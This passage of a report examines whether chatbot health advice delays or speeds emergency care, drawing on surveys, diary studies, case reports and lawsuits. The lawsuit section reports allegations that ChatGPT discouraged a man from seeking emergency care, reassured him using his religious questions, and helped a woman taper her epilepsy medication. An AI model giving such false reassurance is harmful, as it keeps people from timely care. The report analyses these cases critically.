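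Both polls show that people use chatbots to decide whether to get care. In KFF's survey, 41% of users said a major reason for asking was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth a day off for an appointment. It also reports that about four in ten of Gallup's recent users wanted help outside business hours. The alternatives then are often an emergency department or waiting until morning.

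A marketing poll from October 2025, commissioned by the asbestos-disease website The Mesothelioma Center, asked what people would do if AI told them their symptoms were low-risk. Among respondents who had used AI to check symptoms, 39% of Gen Z and 34% of millennials said they would put off seeing a doctor, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z and millennials will delay doctor visits*. The question was hypothetical, and waiting is sensible for most symptoms that really are low-risk.

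### How conversations enter decisions

*More than Decision Support*, the diary study that included the woman who went straight to hospital about her ear, followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. They wrote 587 entries about consultations, of which 478 (81%) involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. The researchers paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation and nothing for days without one, so these numbers probably overstate how often people turn to a chatbot without payment.

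The diaries are more useful for showing when people ask. Some participants consulted a chatbot before they saw a doctor, as the survey questions assume, but they also asked afterward, to decide whether they needed to go back. One woman had a fever that her doctor couldn't explain after blood tests. She got a long list of possible causes from an AI and began ruling them out herself. For someone in her position, a bad answer would cause a delay that many studies don't count, because they stop measuring at the first medical contact.

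The participants were mostly women in their twenties, and all expected to see doctors several times that month. One, aged 21, had chest pain and palpitations and made no clinic visits during the study. Another had dizziness and numbness in an arm and made three visits. Nobody can attribute the difference to a chatbot without knowing what each participant would have done without one.

In *Is it a Reliable Guide*, an interview study of parents who use generative AI, the most prominent use was asking about a child's illness or an unfamiliar symptom, such as fever, vomiting, a cough or the color of a baby's stool, often before contacting a professional. Some of the first-time mothers in *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care* said they asked ChatGPT about simple matters and went to a doctor when symptoms looked severe or persistent. One mother whose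 baby had serious allergies would not rely on the internet at all.

This division of labor is safe only if the parent can recognize which symptoms are severe before choosing whom to ask. A parent who mistakes early sepsis for flu would ask the chatbot. Neither study measured how long sick children waited for care.

### Three cases

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who came to a hospital in Wetzikon, Switzerland, four days after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat. After the procedure, he began to have short spells of double vision. He contacted the doctor who had performed it, who said the spells were harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back.

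When the patient's symptoms came back, he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, about them. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. After reading the answer, he stayed at home. He called an ambulance about 24 hours later, when the third spell began. At the hospital, his left hand was numb and clumsy, but this cleared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. Scans showed no stroke, and he went home after two days with a diagnosis of transient ischemic attack (TIA) and no lasting damage.

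Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi (2026), in *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, report the opposite outcome in Japan. At about 11:40 one morning in August 2025, a man in his early sixties felt discomfort in his chest and neck and pain in his lower molars, and broke into a cold sweat. He blamed his teeth or fatigue. He measured his pulse and blood pressure, which looked close to normal to him, and the nearby heart clinics were closed. At about 11:45 he typed his symptoms into a generative AI system, which told him to contact the emergency services immediately. He asked twice more and got the same answer. At 11:51 he told his family to call, and he reached the hospital at 12:16. Doctors there found a coronary artery 99% narrowed and reopened it by 13:35.

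The third account, TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, was published in September 2026 and is based on a viral Reddit post. At dinner, a father kept dropping his chopsticks. His right hand was numb, his mouth looked slightly uneven and his speech sounded strange. Then he seemed to get better, and his family almost decided that he was tired and should sleep. One of them described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which replied that this could be a stroke and urged them to get emergency help even though he was improving. The article does not give the times of these events.

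| | Man with a TIA | Man with a heart attack | Father at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | After-effect of a heart procedure, with a stroke in the back of his mind | Teeth or fatigue | Tiredness |
| What the user typed | Whether visual disturbance is possible after catheter ablation | Chest and neck discomfort, toothache, cold sweat | The father's symptoms |
| Main message of the answer | Possible, usually temporary, tell your doctor | Contact the emergency services immediately | Possibly a stroke, get emergency help |
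| What happened next | He stayed at home for about 24 hours | He had his family call about six minutes later | The family took him to hospital |

The title of the Swiss report overstates ChatGPT's role in the delay. ChatGPT did advise the man to inform his doctor, a doctor had already reassured him, and he wanted to stay at home. But his doctor had also given him a clear instruction for a second spell, and he did not follow it after reading ChatGPT's answer that the symptom was usually temporary. He later called the doctor's explanation partly incomprehensible and the chatbot's a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment." ChatGPT most likely contributed to the delay by giving him a reason to set the instruction aside, but there is no way to know how much of the 24 hours it accounts for.

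Saenger and colleagues also tried a reworded question, asking ChatGPT whether visual disturbances after the procedure could be a stroke. This time, ChatGPT's advice was not to delay seeking care. The comparison shows how much wording can change the advice, but the new question already mentions stroke, the diagnosis the man needed to hear. A fairer test would have described the double vision, the procedure and the irregular heartbeat without suggesting a cause.

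In the other two cases, the user described symptoms without asking about a harmless cause. That fits the prediction that a chatbot that answers only the question asked won't correct a user's mistaken explanation. However, the Swiss man was also using a much older model, and double vision is a subtler sign than a crooked mouth. Three cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

The Japanese report has the best timing data of the three, but it can't show how much time the man saved. He asked the AI after only about five minutes. The conversation saved him nearly three hours if he would otherwise have taken 3.1 hours to decide, the median in northern Sweden, but perhaps only ten minutes if he would have mentioned the pain to his family ten minutes later. Ikeda and colleagues credit the commanding tone of the answer, which gave no list of possible diagnoses. If they are right,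 an instruction can work without first replacing the person's explanation. But an order to call an ambulance also implies that the problem is serious, so testing their suggestion would take a trial of two wordings.

The dinner story is the weakest as evidence because it depends on a social media post. The symptoms were also the three signs that the FAST campaign taught, so a leaflet on the refrigerator might have worked as well. But the leaflet might not have covered the improvement in symptoms, which was why the family nearly did nothing.

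### Lawsuits and incident reports

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported that a Florida man sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* identified him as Scott Winters, a pastor, and reported that he filed in a California state court.

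Winters had used ChatGPT at length to make sense of recurring dizziness and unstable blood pressure. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports his complaint that the chatbot reviewed his medical information, repeatedly discouraged him from seeking emergency evaluation, and used his earlier questions about religion to assure him that he would recover. He also says he followed its advice to stay largely immobile. Immobility makes blood clots more likely, so he blames ChatGPT both for keeping him from care and for helping to cause the emergency. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations and says that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for medical care.

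If the complaint is accurate, this is a different kind of delay from the one in the Swiss case. Winters had many conversations over a long illness, and the information the chatbot had about him may have made its reassurance more convincing. A test with a single message would not detect that effect.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, have also sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her reduce her epilepsy medicine from 400 milligrams toward zero and reassured her about warning signs. She sent an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The main accusation concerns the medicine, and the case bears on delay only because the reassurance may have kept her from asking a doctor about the warning signs.

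In a widely reported case from Ireland, Warren Tierney, 37, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat, and it told him that cancer was unlikely. Doctors later found advanced cancer of the esophagus. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) classifies this as an AI incident because the advice "directly contributed" to harm, but the OECD labels both the summary and that reasoning as AI-generated. In Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors*, Tierney estimates that the reassurance "probably cost me a couple of months." Cancer at that stage had probably been growing for much longer, and it is unclear whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed his prospects.

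Shorter accounts describe both reduced and increased delay. In Gulf News' *Asking ChatGPT for medical advice*, a doctor in Dubai recalls a patient who treated a tight chest with antacids after reading AI suggestions and later arrived having a heart attack. The case closely resembles the invented man with heartburn, but the doctor gives no times. He also says that early treatment prevented a heart attack, which conflicts with his description of one already in progress.

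MedBound Times' *Reddit User Says AI Chatbot Grok Helped Him Catch Life-Threatening Appendicitis* describes a man who went to an emergency room after 24 hours of severe abdominal pain. The doctor blamed a stomach problem and sent him home with an acid-reducing drug. The pain continued, and he credits the chatbot Grok with recognizing the signs of appendicitis. If his account is right, Grok corrected a doctor's false reassurance. That would not change his prehospital delay, which is measured to his first arrival at the emergency room.

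### What a case can prove

A well-documented case can show that something happens. The Swiss report is strong evidence that some people stay at home because of a chatbot's answer, and the Japanese report is strong evidence that some people act on an urgent warning. When a case includes the chat log, others can see which words the person read and check current models for the same fault. Case reports can't show how often either outcome occurs or which is more common.

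People also delay seeking care for a TIA when they haven't consulted a chatbot. *Delay in Seeking Medical Help following Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or "Mini-Stroke"*, a 2014 interview study, includes an 80-year-old woman who recognized the signs from an earlier stroke. She decided not to bother anybody because she could still speak, and went to hospital only after she found she couldn't write her diary. Three other participants suspected a TIA but waited because it didn't seem severe. If any of them had asked a chatbot while they waited, the delay might have been blamed on its answer.

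With so many users, such stories are bound to occur. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* in Becker's Hospital Review. If they had heart attacks and strokes at the 0.5% yearly rate used earlier, about 29,000 would have one each week. Chatbot users are younger than average, so the real number is probably much smaller. But even a tenth of 29,000 would be almost 3,000 people a week who ask ChatGPT about their health and have a heart attack or stroke within days, whether or not its answer made any difference.

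Few of these cases become public, and those that do are not representative. People sue after an injury or post gratefully on Reddit after a rescue, but someone whom a chatbot correctly told to stay home has nothing to report. Comparing the number of published harms with the number of published rescues therefore gives no estimate of the average effect. Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence than press stories because the parties can demand complete, timestamped chat logs and medical records, though these would still concern people who were badly harmed.

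The table lists the sources by how close they come to measured delay, starting with the closest.

| Source | Population | What it measured | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikeda and colleagues | One man with a heart attack, Japan | Times of onset, AI advice, call and arrival | Probably sooner | He asked after five minutes, so the time saved is unknown |
| Saenger and colleagues | One man with a TIA, Switzerland | About 24 hours between the chat and the ambulance call | Probably later | A doctor had already reassured him |
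| MDLinx, on the Winters lawsuit | One man with a pulmonary embolism, United States | Alleged discouragement from emergency care | Later | One side's account in a dispute |
| TechRadar | One family, from a Reddit post | Recalled decision to get help | Sooner | No times, and it depends on a social media post |
| MedBound Times | One man with appendicitis, from a Reddit post | Recalled warning after an emergency room sent him home | Sooner to the right treatment | Same, and he had already sought care |
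| Grasso and colleagues | 214 emergency patients, Baltimore | Online searching before the visit, and care received | None for delay | No onset times and no specific question about chatbots |
| Raynes and Maese | Recent users among more than 5,500 American adults | 14% skipped a visit because of AI | Fewer visits, unknown for emergencies | Almost none of the visits can have been emergencies |
| Raynes and Maese | Same survey | 22% said AI helped them identify issues earlier | Possibly sooner | Identifying an issue is not getting care |
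| KFF | Chatbot users among 1,343 American adults | 42% did not follow up on a physical health question | Unclear | Many had no reason to see anyone |
| *More than Decision Support* | 25 patients, China | Diaries of consultations over four weeks | Sooner in at least one case | Young, paid per consultation, no comparison group |
| *Is it a Reliable Guide* | Parents who use generative AI | Recalled reasons for asking | Unclear | No record of when a sick child reached care |
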